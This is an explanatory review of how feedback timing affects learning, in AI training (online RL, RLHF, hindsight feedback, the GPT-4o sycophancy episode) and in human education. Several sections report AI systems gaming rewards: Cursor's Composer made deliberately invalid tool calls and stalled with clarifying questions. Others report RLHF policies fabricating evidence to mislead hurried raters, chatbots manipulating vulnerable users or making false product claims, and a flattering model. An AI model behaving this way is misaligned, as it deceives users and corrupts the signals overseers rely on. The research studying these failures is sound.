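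Theory supports treating faster updates and better-chosen comparisons as separate gains. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, analysed an online method that favours answers whose rewards are uncertain. In their example, one answer is good and two are equally bad. The method can keep comparing the two bad answers, which never shows that both are worse than the good one. With at least 16% probability, this continues for a number of comparisons that grows exponentially with the range of rewards divided by the strength of the KL penalty. If that ratio is 10, it lasts about 11,000 comparisons, even though the policy updates after each one.

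The Gemma experiment used a reward model in place of human raters. Google had based it on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model than Gemma, and trained it on real human choices. It produced ratings instantly and applied a single standard, while real raters differ in their values. The experiment also used this reward model to score the final policies, so a policy that had learned to exploit its errors would have appeared to improve.

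The experiment also leaves out the wait for human answers. Collecting 20,000 comparisons takes 313 batches of 64, which would take more than ten months if people needed a day to return each batch. An offline developer waits only once, because raters can label all 200,000 pairs in parallel. Needing fewer labels is therefore most useful when raters are on call or the labels are very expensive.

Asghari and colleagues also project a 1,000-fold saving, with a million comparisons achieving as much as a billion. They fitted a simple curve to each method's results and extended it. For offline training, the curve extends to 5,000 times the largest dataset in the experiment, so the projection is much less certain than the tenfold saving they observed.

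### When delay adds to the loss and when it multiplies it

A branch of theory called online learning studies how much a learner loses when its feedback arrives late. The learner makes a series of decisions, and its regret is the reward the best fixed strategy would have earned minus the reward the learner earned. In many problems without delay, the best guarantee is that regret after T decisions grows roughly as √T, so the average regret per decision shrinks towards zero.

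*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) showed that the effect of a delay depends on the environment. In a stochastic problem, each option's rewards come from a fixed distribution, so their order doesn't matter. The learner can store late feedback and use it as if it had just arrived. The delay then increases regret only by a fixed amount, because the learner makes extra poor decisions while it waits for feedback.

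In an adversarial problem, the rewards can change in any way from one decision to the next. One solution for a delay of τ decisions is to run τ + 1 copies of the learner and let them take turns, so that each copy gets its feedback before it has to decide again. But each copy learns from only a small share of the decisions. If the regret without delay is at most f(T), the guarantee becomes:

regret with delay ≤ (τ + 1) × f(T / (τ + 1))

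When f(T) is √T, the delay multiplies the regret by √(τ + 1). *Online Learning with Local Permutations and Delayed Feedback* (2017) gives the two bounds as √T + τ for stochastic problems and √(τT) for adversarial ones. The table applies these bounds without constants.

| Decisions | Delay, in decisions | Regret without delay | With delay, stochastic | With delay, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
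| 1 million | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 10,000 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 1,000 | 11,000 | 100,000 |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 1,000,000 |

When feedback arrives 10,000 decisions late, a longer run reduces the penalty in the stochastic case from 11 times the undelayed regret to 2 times, but the penalty in the adversarial case stays at 100 times. A coding assistant whose users keep making similar requests is probably closer to the stochastic case. A spam filter is closer to the adversarial case because spammers adapt to every update, so a faster loop should help it more.

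These results are upper bounds. Joulani and colleagues believed the contrast was real, but matching lower bounds existed only for problems in which the learner also sees what its other options would have earned. Their stochastic result also assumes that the delay is unrelated to the outcome. Software often breaks that assumption, because a suggestion that fails to compile gets negative feedback within seconds, while a subtle bug may take months to appear.

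### Learning from users within hours

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains two of its models on how users respond to them. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next update takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

They illustrate the reward with a simple scheme in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If a user will accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns this much on average:

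0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The policy therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and possible edits elsewhere in the code. The training method gives an unbiased update only for suggestions from the current version of the policy, so Cursor has to deploy each new version before collecting the next round of data.

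The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If that increase is relative to the old rate, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), with fewer interruptions.

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, has a slower feedback loop because its tasks take longer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from user interactions, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, tests it for regressions and releases it. In an A/B test, which gives different users different versions, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response time fell by 10.3%.

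These are Cursor's own figures, given without baseline rates, sample sizes or margins of error. For both models, Cursor compared a newly trained version with an earlier one. The results suggest that learning from users works, but they don't show how much of the gain came from speed, because Cursor didn't compare a fast loop with a slow one.

Jackson and colleagues say that users' responses are a noisy signal, so each update needs a large batch even when the data is on-policy. For example, if half of all edits stay in the code, a one-point difference between two versions reaches twice its standard error only after about 20,000 edits from each. This limits how fast a smaller company can run its loop. With a thousandth of Tab's traffic, it would need two to three months to collect as many requests as Tab handles in one cycle.

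Composer also learned to exploit its reward in two ways. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which protected it from negative rewards. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Later, Composer began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward after its monitoring showed that the model was making fewer edits.

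Jackson and colleagues argue that exploits are a bigger risk in live training but also easier to catch, because real users notice when they aren't getting what they need. This helps only if users' annoyance affects the reward or someone is watching the right measurement. With the broken tool calls, Cursor was discarding the examples that would have shown the problem. A fast loop also lets an exploit spread sooner. The trigger phrase in the earlier worked example took 142 updates to reach half of all answers. At one such update every five hours, this would take about a month.

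### How much harm happens before the next update?

A fast loop most clearly helps limit how often a known type of mistake recurs. Suppose an assistant handles a million interactions a day and has a flaw that affects 1% of them, or 10,000 a day. If the assistant is updated every five hours and the next update removes the flaw, it occurs about 2,100 times before the fix. With updates every 90 days, it occurs 900,000 times. If each update only halves the flaw's rate, the totals roughly double, to 4,200 and 1.8 million.

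The advantage of a faster loop depends on the flaw being common enough to notice. A flaw that affects one interaction in a million has only a 19% chance of appearing within five hours, or about 208,000 interactions. Even if it appeared, a single example would be hard to learn from, especially when the signal is noisy. For rare flaws, the time it takes to collect enough cases matters more than the length of the update cycle.

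In *Low Stakes Alignment*, Paul Christiano uses fast feedback to simplify the problem of AI alignment. He calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so people care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect data and retrain. Developers then don't have to anticipate every difficult case. The system may behave badly for a while when it meets a new kind of input, but training on the new cases corrects it, and the total harm from the mistakes stays small.

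His formal version uses ρ for the most that one decision can cost and k for the latency, counted in decisions. Over T decisions, the goal is for the system's total loss, compared with an aligned one, to grow no faster than:

ρ × k × √T

Dividing by T gives an average loss per decision of ρk/√T, which falls as the system keeps running. If the latency is halved, the system needs only a quarter as many decisions to reach a given average loss. Christiano notes that the standard proof of such bounds covers only convex problems, which have no misleading local optima. Training a neural network isn't a convex problem, so for real systems the bound is a reasonable expectation but not a theorem.

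The argument fails when a single error is irreversible. If an agent deletes a company's only backup, the damage is done before any update, and retraining can only prevent a repetition. In the formula, ρ is so large that even a very small k doesn't help. Christiano also excludes systems that could quickly corrupt their own training process or take control of resources from people, because later feedback could no longer correct them. High-stakes actions need to be checked before they happen, however short the loop is.

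A faster loop also fails when the feedback is wrong. Christiano assumes at first that developers can calculate exactly how good each decision was, in which case more updates bring the system closer to the goal. In the case of Composer's clarifying questions, the feedback was wrong, and each update made the model less willing to edit until people changed the reward. Christiano warns that if people can't understand what AI systems are doing, a situation could deteriorate through thousands of small changes, each harmless alone. He also accepts that the value of some decisions depends on facts that emerge only years later, and a five-hour loop has to train on a guess about them.

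## What do quick judgements miss that later ones catch?

A faster loop is clearly better when quick labels are as accurate as slow ones, but often they aren't. Sometimes the rater has too little time to check the output and misses a mistake that a longer look would catch. At other times the consequences haven't happened yet. A customer who has just received shopping advice can't know whether the product will suit them, even after another hour of thought.

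### Raters in a hurry

In *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing*, Krishna, Hata and colleagues (2016) deliberately rushed their raters. Crowd workers watched a stream of images, each shown for a tenth of a second, and pressed a key whenever they saw a target, such as a dog. The researchers told them in the instructions to expect to miss some. In a separate calibration test, people reacted about 378 milliseconds after the right image appeared. By then, the stream had moved on by three images, so almost every keypress landed on the wrong one.

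To recover the right labels, a program spread the credit for each keypress over the images shown about 400 milliseconds earlier. Each worker saw the images in a different random order, so a dog image received credit from most workers, while the images next to it differed from worker to worker. In a stream of 100 images with five dogs, any other image has about a 10% chance of landing right beside a dog. The chance that the same image does so in all five workers' streams is about one in 100,000.

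Five rushed workers together spent half a second on each image, while three workers who set their own pace and took a majority vote spent a total of 5.1 seconds. Both groups were right about 97% of the images they marked as positive, but the rushed workers found only 81% of the target images, compared with 96% for the others. On one task, ten rushed workers also found 96%, with about a fifth of the labour. The rushed method also worked for judging the mood of tweets and the topic of short articles, where it cut labour about tenfold.

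Some of the remaining errors were systematic. Of the images that the rushed workers missed, 72% were unusual examples of their category. Krishna and colleagues warn that a dataset of dogs built this way would contain too few rare breeds. Rushed workers were also poor at noticing when something was absent, and caught only 31% of the images without a dog when asked to react to them.

Unlike the images in that experiment, a policy in training can change in response to the labels. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens to time-limited human judgement once a policy has trained on an imitation of it. One policy answered questions about long passages, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice, and another wrote programs.

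The training rewards stood in for human raters. For the questions, Wen and colleagues used two reward models in separate runs. One was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers, and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. In a pilot study for the programs, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests before deciding, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem.

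After training, 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience judged the outputs without knowing which model had produced them. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. The table compares their verdicts on outputs from before and after training. The columns on wrong outputs cover only the tasks the model got wrong both times.

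| Task and training reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong outputs accepted, before | Wrong outputs accepted, after | All verdicts wrong, before | All verdicts wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Questions, task-specific | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

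The outputs were hardly more often correct after training than before. If the evaluators' errors on programs had been random, replacing one clean label would have taken about seven of their labels before training and about 135 afterwards. In the second row, evaluators were wrong more than half the time after training, so a majority vote would have been wrong even more often.

The trained model's outputs had become harder to check. Evaluators hadn't become lazier, since they spent slightly longer on its programs and wrote slightly more tests. The model made up more plausible evidence and stopped contradicting itself when it defended a wrong answer. Its wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full test suite. The untrained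 model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the suite but failed the evaluator's first test.

*Is the Evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' Valid?*, a later check by Fluri, Chandna and Carroll, cast doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary RLHF. They found that the reward models for the questions never saw the passage, and that the policy saw only its first few hundred tokens, which in about 87% of cases were not enough to determine the answer. In their reruns, the trained policy gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time. Because it could not learn to answer correctly, it could earn more reward mainly by making its arguments more persuasive.

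They repeated the Chatbot Arena run with a newer model that reasoned before answering, and gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they used the new model but cut the passage as before, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the original policy learned so little, but the choice of model or prompt must also have contributed to the decline in its accuracy.

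Wen's team replied, in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, that they deliberately withheld the passage to imitate raters who have no time to check a long source. Many raters do lack that time, but this doesn't justify hiding the passage from the policy. Fluri and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation. Their finding still narrows the original claim, because a policy that can find the right answer gains less by misleading a hurried rater. The danger is greatest when the task is too hard for the policy and the rater doesn't have time to check the answer.

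### Rating advice before acting on it

More time would have helped Wen's evaluators, but it can't help someone rate advice they haven't yet acted on. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *RLHS*, using a chatbot that advises customers in an online shop. A customer needs one feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and chooses among three products. The chatbot has a table of every product's features, but the customer has to ask the chatbot about them.

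The customer's true utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the feature. For buying a product with the feature, it is the lowest price among such products divided by the price paid. If the cheapest television with the feature costs $1,438 and the customer pays $1,860 for another that has it, the utility is 0.77.

A rating given straight after the conversation reflects what Liang and colleagues call foresight value, which is how well the customer expects things to turn out. Hindsight value is how well they should turn out given what is actually known about the products. In simplified form, the same formula covers both:

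value = Σ P(s) × U(s)

Here s is a possible state of the world, such as the television having or lacking 8K, and U(s) is the customer's utility in that state. For foresight value, P(s) is the probability the customer assigns to s after talking to the chatbot. For hindsight value, P(s) comes from a source that the chatbot's answer can't influence, such as a simulator without access to the conversation.

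In one of the recorded conversations, the chatbot said the cheapest television had 8K resolution, though the product table didn't list its resolution. Suppose the television is worth 1 to the customer if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't. If the customer is 90% sure it does, the foresight value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. If only a quarter of such televisions have 8K, the hindsight value is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5. The false claim raises the customer's immediate rating but doesn't make the television any better.

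Liang and colleagues address this by showing the rater a likely outcome before asking for a rating. A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, made the purchase and simulated the result. It then picked which of two shops had given the better service. In all ten scenarios checked, its preference matched that of the majority of 30 people. The team collected 10,000 training comparisons for each kind of adviser and trained one chatbot on immediate feedback and another on feedback given after the simulated outcome.

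With immediate feedback, Llama-2-7B's average satisfaction rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. An average that low means at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something without the feature they needed. With simulated outcomes, the average rating was lower, at 0.41, but true utility was higher, at 0.18. The same pattern appeared with chatbots that recommended restaurants and courses.

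Liang and colleagues then tested the chatbots on 200 people. The researchers told each person what to look for, and each person chose from prepared questions and answers. After deciding whether to buy, they rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers could return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

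| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate satisfaction, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction in hindsight, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' immediate satisfaction ratings differed by about a third of a standard error, so a developer who looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot. Their hindsight ratings differed by more than five standard errors. Among people who used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, immediate ratings had no significant correlation with true utility. The study is an easy test of hindsight feedback, though, because people learned the outcome within minutes and had not spent their own money.

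### Can a poor simulator still help?

A language model can simulate the outcomes used to train a chatbot. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator's mistakes do limited harm because they don't depend on what the chatbot says. If the simulator wrongly makes a third of 8K televisions faulty, the chatbot can't change that by praising them. But the chatbot's praise can cause a hopeful customer to misjudge a television.

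Liang and colleagues tested this by replacing the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter model, which predicts outcomes less accurately. True utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, and was still far higher than the −0.71 from immediate feedback. This supports the argument, but only in a shop where the outcome is whether a product has a listed feature. They acknowledge that consequences that depend on a chain of later events are much harder to simulate.

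The argument is also incomplete, because the chatbot's recommendations decide which outcomes the simulator has to predict, even though its words can't influence the simulator. If the simulator is too optimistic about one brand, a policy can learn to exploit that error by recommending the brand, without having to mislead anyone.

Raters can also judge only the outcomes they see. Liang and colleagues report a failure involving a customer who wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. One suitable model cost $770 and another $950. The chatbot trained on simulated outcomes mentioned only the $950 model, and the customer bought it. The outcome looked good because the racks were adjustable, but the customer never learned about the cheaper model. A rater who saw the full product table would notice the omission, but such a table rarely exists outside a simulation.

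### Thumbs-up ratings and the GPT-4o update

The best-known case of immediate user feedback going wrong in a released product is OpenAI's April 25, 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

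The update added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, says this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the update's changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. A user who gives a thumbs-up to encouragement to quit a job does so before quitting, so the rating can't reflect how the decision turned out.

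Slower judgement did produce a warning. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter account, reports that some testers found the model slightly "off", but OpenAI went ahead because users in A/B tests had responded well. Nobody had told the testers to look for sycophancy, and the A/B tests could hardly have exposed a problem with the new reward, because they too measured users' early reactions.

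In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that besides restoring the older version, it would refine its training methods and system prompts to discourage sycophancy, add safeguards for honesty, and give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. OpenAI's explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because the update changed several things at once and the company has not published a comparison that isolates the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

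In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on ratings from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while treating everyone else well. At that rate, a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Additional safety training and AI judges that filtered the training data helped in some settings, but in others the manipulation became subtler.

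### Asking again after two days

Real hindsight feedback requires someone to go back to users after they have acted. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension, BITE, that does this. It detects chatbot conversations about subjects such as travel, shopping or homework and asks the user for ratings straight away. When the user later opens an email that seems related, such as a booking confirmation, the extension shows the old conversation and asks for new ratings.

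Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations and collected both immediate and later ratings for 71 of them, on average 44 hours apart. When people changed their ratings, they usually lowered them. Trust ratings fell in 32 cases and rose in 8, and accuracy ratings fell in 20 and rose in 3. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that it was no longer in force.

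Only the fall in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), and this is weak evidence because the study had only eight participants and tested five rated qualities. Being asked repeatedly may also have made people more critical, as one participant reported. A related email is only a rough sign that something has happened. More than two-thirds of the conversations were about homework. Gebreegziabher and colleagues did not train a model on the ratings, so their study shows that delayed ratings can differ from immediate ones, but not that training on them would produce a better policy.

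*ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies whether AI agents can use delayed feedback themselves. The agents worked through several simulated weeks of real news, market prices and Reddit posts, replayed in order. In two of the eight tasks, they could see within hours how their decisions had turned out. One task was to send an alert before news moved a market price, and the other was to predict which Reddit posts would become popular.

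The agents' weights never changed. In one method, the agent received a daily summary of its past decisions and their results. In the other, three copies of the agent started together, and each day the only decisions that counted were those of the copy with the best record so far. The table gives average scores out of 100 on the Reddit task for agents that chose how long to sleep between checks.

| Model | No feedback | Daily summary | Best of three copies |
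|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 luna | 43.3 | 37.0 | 49.2 |
| Qwen3.7-plus | 23.9 | 37.9 | 32.1 |

Choosing among three copies improved the Reddit score in all six combinations of model and scheduling method, at about 1.6 times the cost. On the market task, neither method helped consistently. Repeated runs of the same agent often differed by more than 10 points, so most single comparisons are unreliable. Agents also tended to keep their initial strategy. One that checked Reddit every 12 hours scored 5.5, while one that checked every six hours scored 38. Switching to a copy with a better strategy worked more reliably than telling an agent about its mistakes.

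### What waiting costs

Waiting reduces the number of labels, because people drop out or never act on the advice. BITE lost 61% of its conversations this way and ended up with about 4.4 pairs of ratings per person per week. At that rate, collecting 10,000 pairs, the number of comparisons Liang and colleagues had for one chatbot, would take about 1,100 people two weeks. BITE's participants received $40 to $100 each, or about $4.50 to $11.30 per pair, several times the price of an ordinary human preference example.

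A late outcome is also harder to attribute to a single cause. One of BITE's participants planned a trip using a chatbot's itinerary, but changed the schedule and used other services to look for hotels. If the trip had gone badly, the fault might have been the chatbot's, the other services' or the traveller's. This is the credit assignment problem again, except that people and services other than the policy now take many of the steps.

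Luck also adds noise to outcomes. Suppose good advice leads to a good outcome 60% of the time and bad advice 40% of the time. An outcome used to label the advice as good or bad is then wrong 40% of the time. If these errors are random, 25 outcomes give as much information as one error-free label. To estimate how often a new model gives better advice, a developer would need about 625 outcomes to match the accuracy of unlimited immediate ratings with a bias of 10 percentage points.

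Simulation avoids much of the wait for real outcomes, and it can produce many possible outcomes for the same piece of advice, which averages out luck. However, any bias in the simulator affects the feedback. Real outcomes are still useful for measuring that bias, even when they are too few or too late to train the policy directly. A team that updates its model every five hours will have released nearly 300 versions by the time a two-month outcome arrives, but what the team learns from it about the simulator or the raters may still hold.

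## What does research on human learners say about feedback timing?

Late feedback helps train a model when waiting makes the judgement more accurate. Psychologists have studied whether delay helps people learn even when the correction itself is the same. In a typical experiment, people study some facts and take a first test. Some see the correct answers immediately and others after a delay, and everyone takes a final test later.

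At first, most researchers expected immediate feedback to work better. *Learning from Feedback* (Smith and Kimball, 2010) explains that until the mid-1960s psychologists generally assumed people learn facts the way animals learn responses, and a reward affects an animal most when it comes within seconds of the response. Then Brackbill and colleagues found that schoolchildren learned to pick the right one of two options better when feedback was delayed by a few seconds. Other researchers found the same advantage with older students and with delays of up to four days, and it became known as the delay-retention effect.

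### What counts as a delay?

In these studies, "delayed" feedback can come anywhere from a few seconds to three weeks later, and the timing of "immediate" feedback varies too. In *Delaying feedback promotes transfer of knowledge despite student preferences* (2014), engineering students received feedback on their weekly homework either just after the deadline or a week later. A student who finished two days early would have waited two days for the "immediate" feedback, longer than the delay in many laboratory studies. *Timing's not everything* (2024), a study in medical education, compared feedback after each multiple-choice question with feedback after a block of questions and found no difference.

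Studies of language learning also define feedback timing inconsistently. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023) make this complaint about the word "immediate" in *Immediate Text-Based Feedback Timing on Foreign Language Online Assignments*, and Li, Ou and Lee (2025) describe three definitions of delay in *The timing of corrective feedback in second language learning*. Some researchers compare corrections during a task with corrections after it, and others compare corrections right after a mistake with corrections perhaps a week later. A third group measures the delay from the grammar lesson, so even "delayed" learners may hear about a mistake as soon as they make it.

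The definition of "delayed" matters because the timing of a correction affects what learners can do with it. Someone corrected in the middle of a conversation can use the correction in the next sentence. Li, Ou and Lee conclude that corrections during conversation-like tasks generally work better than corrections afterwards, although three studies found no advantage. In four studies of drill exercises, where each question stands alone, timing made no difference. *Optimal timing of treatment for errors in second language learning*, a systematic review, covers 14 studies in which "delayed" meant after a task or an interview. Immediate correction worked better in eight of them and delayed correction in one, while the other five found no difference.

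### Why the results conflict

In 1988, Kulik and Kulik reviewed 53 studies of feedback timing in verbal learning. Studies that used real classroom quizzes and teaching materials usually favoured immediate feedback. Experiments on how people learn the content of a test usually favoured delayed feedback, and laboratory studies with lists of items gave mixed results. Smith and Kimball report a similar conflict among 39 studies of long-term retention. Delayed feedback did significantly better in 16 of them and immediate feedback in 12, while 11 found no significant effect. If timing never mattered, chance would produce about one significant result in each direction. Unless very many null results went unpublished, some difference between the studies must explain why their results conflict.

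One possible explanation for better scores after delayed feedback is simply that students see the answers closer to the final test. Suppose they take a quiz on Monday and the final test the following Monday. Those who see the answers on the first Monday have seven days to forget them, while those who see them on Thursday have only four.

Researchers can correct for this by testing the second group three days later, so that both groups have seven days to forget. But the second group then takes its final test ten days after the quiz instead of seven. The time from quiz to final test always equals the delay plus the time from feedback to final test, so any experiment that changes the delay must also change at least one of the other two intervals.

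In *Delayed versus immediate feedback in children's and adults' vocabulary learning*, Metcalfe, Kornell and Finn (2009) tested whether this timing problem explained the benefit of delay. Sixth-grade children scored better on the final test after delayed feedback, whether or not the researchers equalized the time to that test. In *Immediate Versus Delayed Feedback on Learning*, Lu, Sales and Heffernan (2021) also kept that time constant, in a study of second-language learning. Immediate feedback worked better for conceptual knowledge, and timing made no difference to situational knowledge. The timing problem therefore can't explain every result in favour of delay, but older results are hard to trust when the studies didn't control for it.

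Some results in favour of immediate feedback are also flawed. *The role of feedback during academic testing* (Dihoff, Brosvic and Epstein, 2003) found that students did best in the final examination on questions for which they had received immediate feedback. They remembered more of the answers and repeated fewer of their mistakes. However, Butler, Karpicke and Roediger (2007) point out that the students with immediate feedback kept answering until they were right, whereas those with delayed feedback read the correct answer the next day. Students may learn more from working out an answer than from reading it, regardless of when they do so.

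### The same experiment in 38 classes

Emily Fyfe and Ben Motz, psychologists at Indiana University, took part in a much larger test. *ManyClasses 1* (2021) ran one experiment in 38 college classes at the same time. Campus Technology's *Indiana U Researchers Create New Model for Studying Student Learning at Scale* (2021) reports about 2,081 students in 17 disciplines, on 15 campuses of five American universities. Students received feedback on assignments either immediately or a few days later, and the researchers compared their results on later class assessments. They randomized the timing within each class, so a good teacher or an easy subject could not favour either timing.

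The estimated effect of feedback timing was 0.002, where zero means no difference, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05. An average near zero can result from opposite effects in different classes, so the researchers also tested whether 40 characteristics of the classes and students changed the effect, and found that none clearly did. They saw hints of a modest advantage for delayed feedback in some kinds of class, but had too few of those classes to be sure.

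The engineering course may be an example, since its students preferred immediate feedback, but those who waited a week for it did better on exam problems they hadn't seen before. That result comes from one course, and if the exam dates were fixed, the delayed feedback also came a week closer to the exam.

Waiting a few days for feedback probably does little harm in an ordinary college class, so a teacher may lose nothing by using that time to write more careful comments. The result applies less clearly to a beginner practising pronunciation, who could make the same mistake hundreds of times before being corrected.

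### Does constant feedback make learners dependent?

Fast feedback can also be frequent, and many researchers who study movement believe that too much feedback harms learning. In their experiments, people practise a movement and hear how they did after every attempt or only some. The guidance hypothesis, which Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter proposed in 1984, predicts that constant feedback improves performance during practice but worsens it later, when the feedback is gone. As Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite explain in *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning*, feedback should help people who use it to reduce their errors and harm those who come to rely on it. For instance, an archer who hears where every arrow lands might keep adjusting for the last miss and never learn what a good shot feels like.

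Textbooks present it as a basic principle that constant feedback harms learning and less frequent feedback harms performance during practice, but the experimental results are mixed. Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer (2007) list several experiments in which constant feedback did not harm learning, or in which less frequent feedback did not harm performance during practice. McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance*, combined results from 61 papers and 2,228 people. They found that reducing feedback frequency had no significant effect on performance during practice, shortly afterwards or after a longer delay.

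*Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change* looked specifically for the predicted change over time in 37 studies with 1,145 people, following a plan registered in advance. Less frequent feedback had an advantage of 0.06 standard deviations on tests soon after practice and 0.21 on tests about a day later. The difference was in the predicted direction but far from statistically significant (p = 0.47). The two analyses searched the same databases for the same kind of experiment, so they don't count as independent evidence.

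The studies were also very small, averaging about 31 people. If the true effect were 0.21, a study of that size with two equal groups would have less than a 10% chance of detecting it. An 80% chance would require about 360 people in each group. The hypothesis could still be right, but decades of small experiments have not settled it.

### Rewards, answers and explanations

The content of feedback has a much clearer effect than its timing. *The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020) combined 435 studies of feedback in education. It measured each effect as d, the difference between average results with and without feedback, divided by the standard deviation. The table shows the results for three kinds of feedback. The last column, calculated from d, gives the share of learners with feedback who would do better than the average learner without it.

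| Kind of feedback | Number of effects | Average d | 95% interval | Learners above the no-feedback average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward or punishment | 39 | 0.24 | 0.06 to 0.43 | 59% |
| Corrective (right or wrong, with the correct answer) | 238 | 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.55 | 68% |
| High-information | 42 | 0.99 | 0.82 to 1.15 | 84% |

High-information feedback gives students the correction and helps them monitor their own work. Wisniewski and colleagues suggest that it works so well because students learn why they made a mistake and how to avoid it next time.

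The fourfold gap between the top and bottom rows is probably too large. The three kinds of feedback come from different studies, with different tasks and age groups, and results varied widely within each kind. Publication bias also seems to have inflated the averages, since the average effect was 0.49 in journal articles and only 0.36 in dissertations. Effects were also larger in studies without a control group (0.63) than in controlled studies (0.42). Wisniewski and colleagues did not compare immediate with delayed feedback.

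In *Supporting learning from text*, Swart, Nielen and Sikkema-de Jong examined the content and timing of feedback in 104 comparisons with 6,124 readers. When feedback came directly after a text, giving the correct answer or an explanation worked better than only marking the reader's answer right or wrong. When feedback interrupted the reading, its content made no difference, and feedback of any kind helped less. Readers may have had little attention left for an explanation while they were still making sense of the text.

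Explanations also help more on some questions than on others. In an experiment by Butler, Godbole and Marsh that Swart and colleagues describe, students who received explanations did better on questions that required an inference than students who received only the correct answers, but no better on questions about definitions.

### Do the same mechanisms exist in a model?

These experiments studied only people, so they can't show directly whether feedback timing affects models in the same way. The comparison has to rest on why timing affects human learning, and on whether anything similar happens when a training algorithm updates a model's weights.

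The oldest explanation for why timing matters is that a reward strengthens whatever the learner has just done, and that the link between action and reward weakens within seconds. A training program doesn't have this problem, because it stores each output and can match it with a reward that arrives a month later. Delay makes this matching harder only when the reward comes from events that many people and systems helped to cause.

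Smith and Kimball favour spacing as the explanation for the benefits of delayed feedback. They taught 121 students trivia and gave feedback either after each question or at least several minutes later. Delay made students more likely to remember answers they had initially got right, but had little effect on whether they corrected their mistakes. For the answers they already knew, late feedback worked as a second study session, and people remember more when sessions are spread out. Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed practice in verbal recall tasks*, reviewed 317 experiments on spacing and found that the best gap between sessions is longer when the final test is further away.

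The human evidence for spacing is no reason to slow down a training loop, because a late reward doesn't give a model a second study session. If a program grades a policy's answer a day late and nothing else has updated the policy in the meantime, the grade changes the weights exactly as it would have if given at once. If other updates have intervened, the answer is stale, which at best does no harm. The closest equivalent to spacing in machine training is the interval before a run returns to the same question, and developers can set that interval without delaying any grades.

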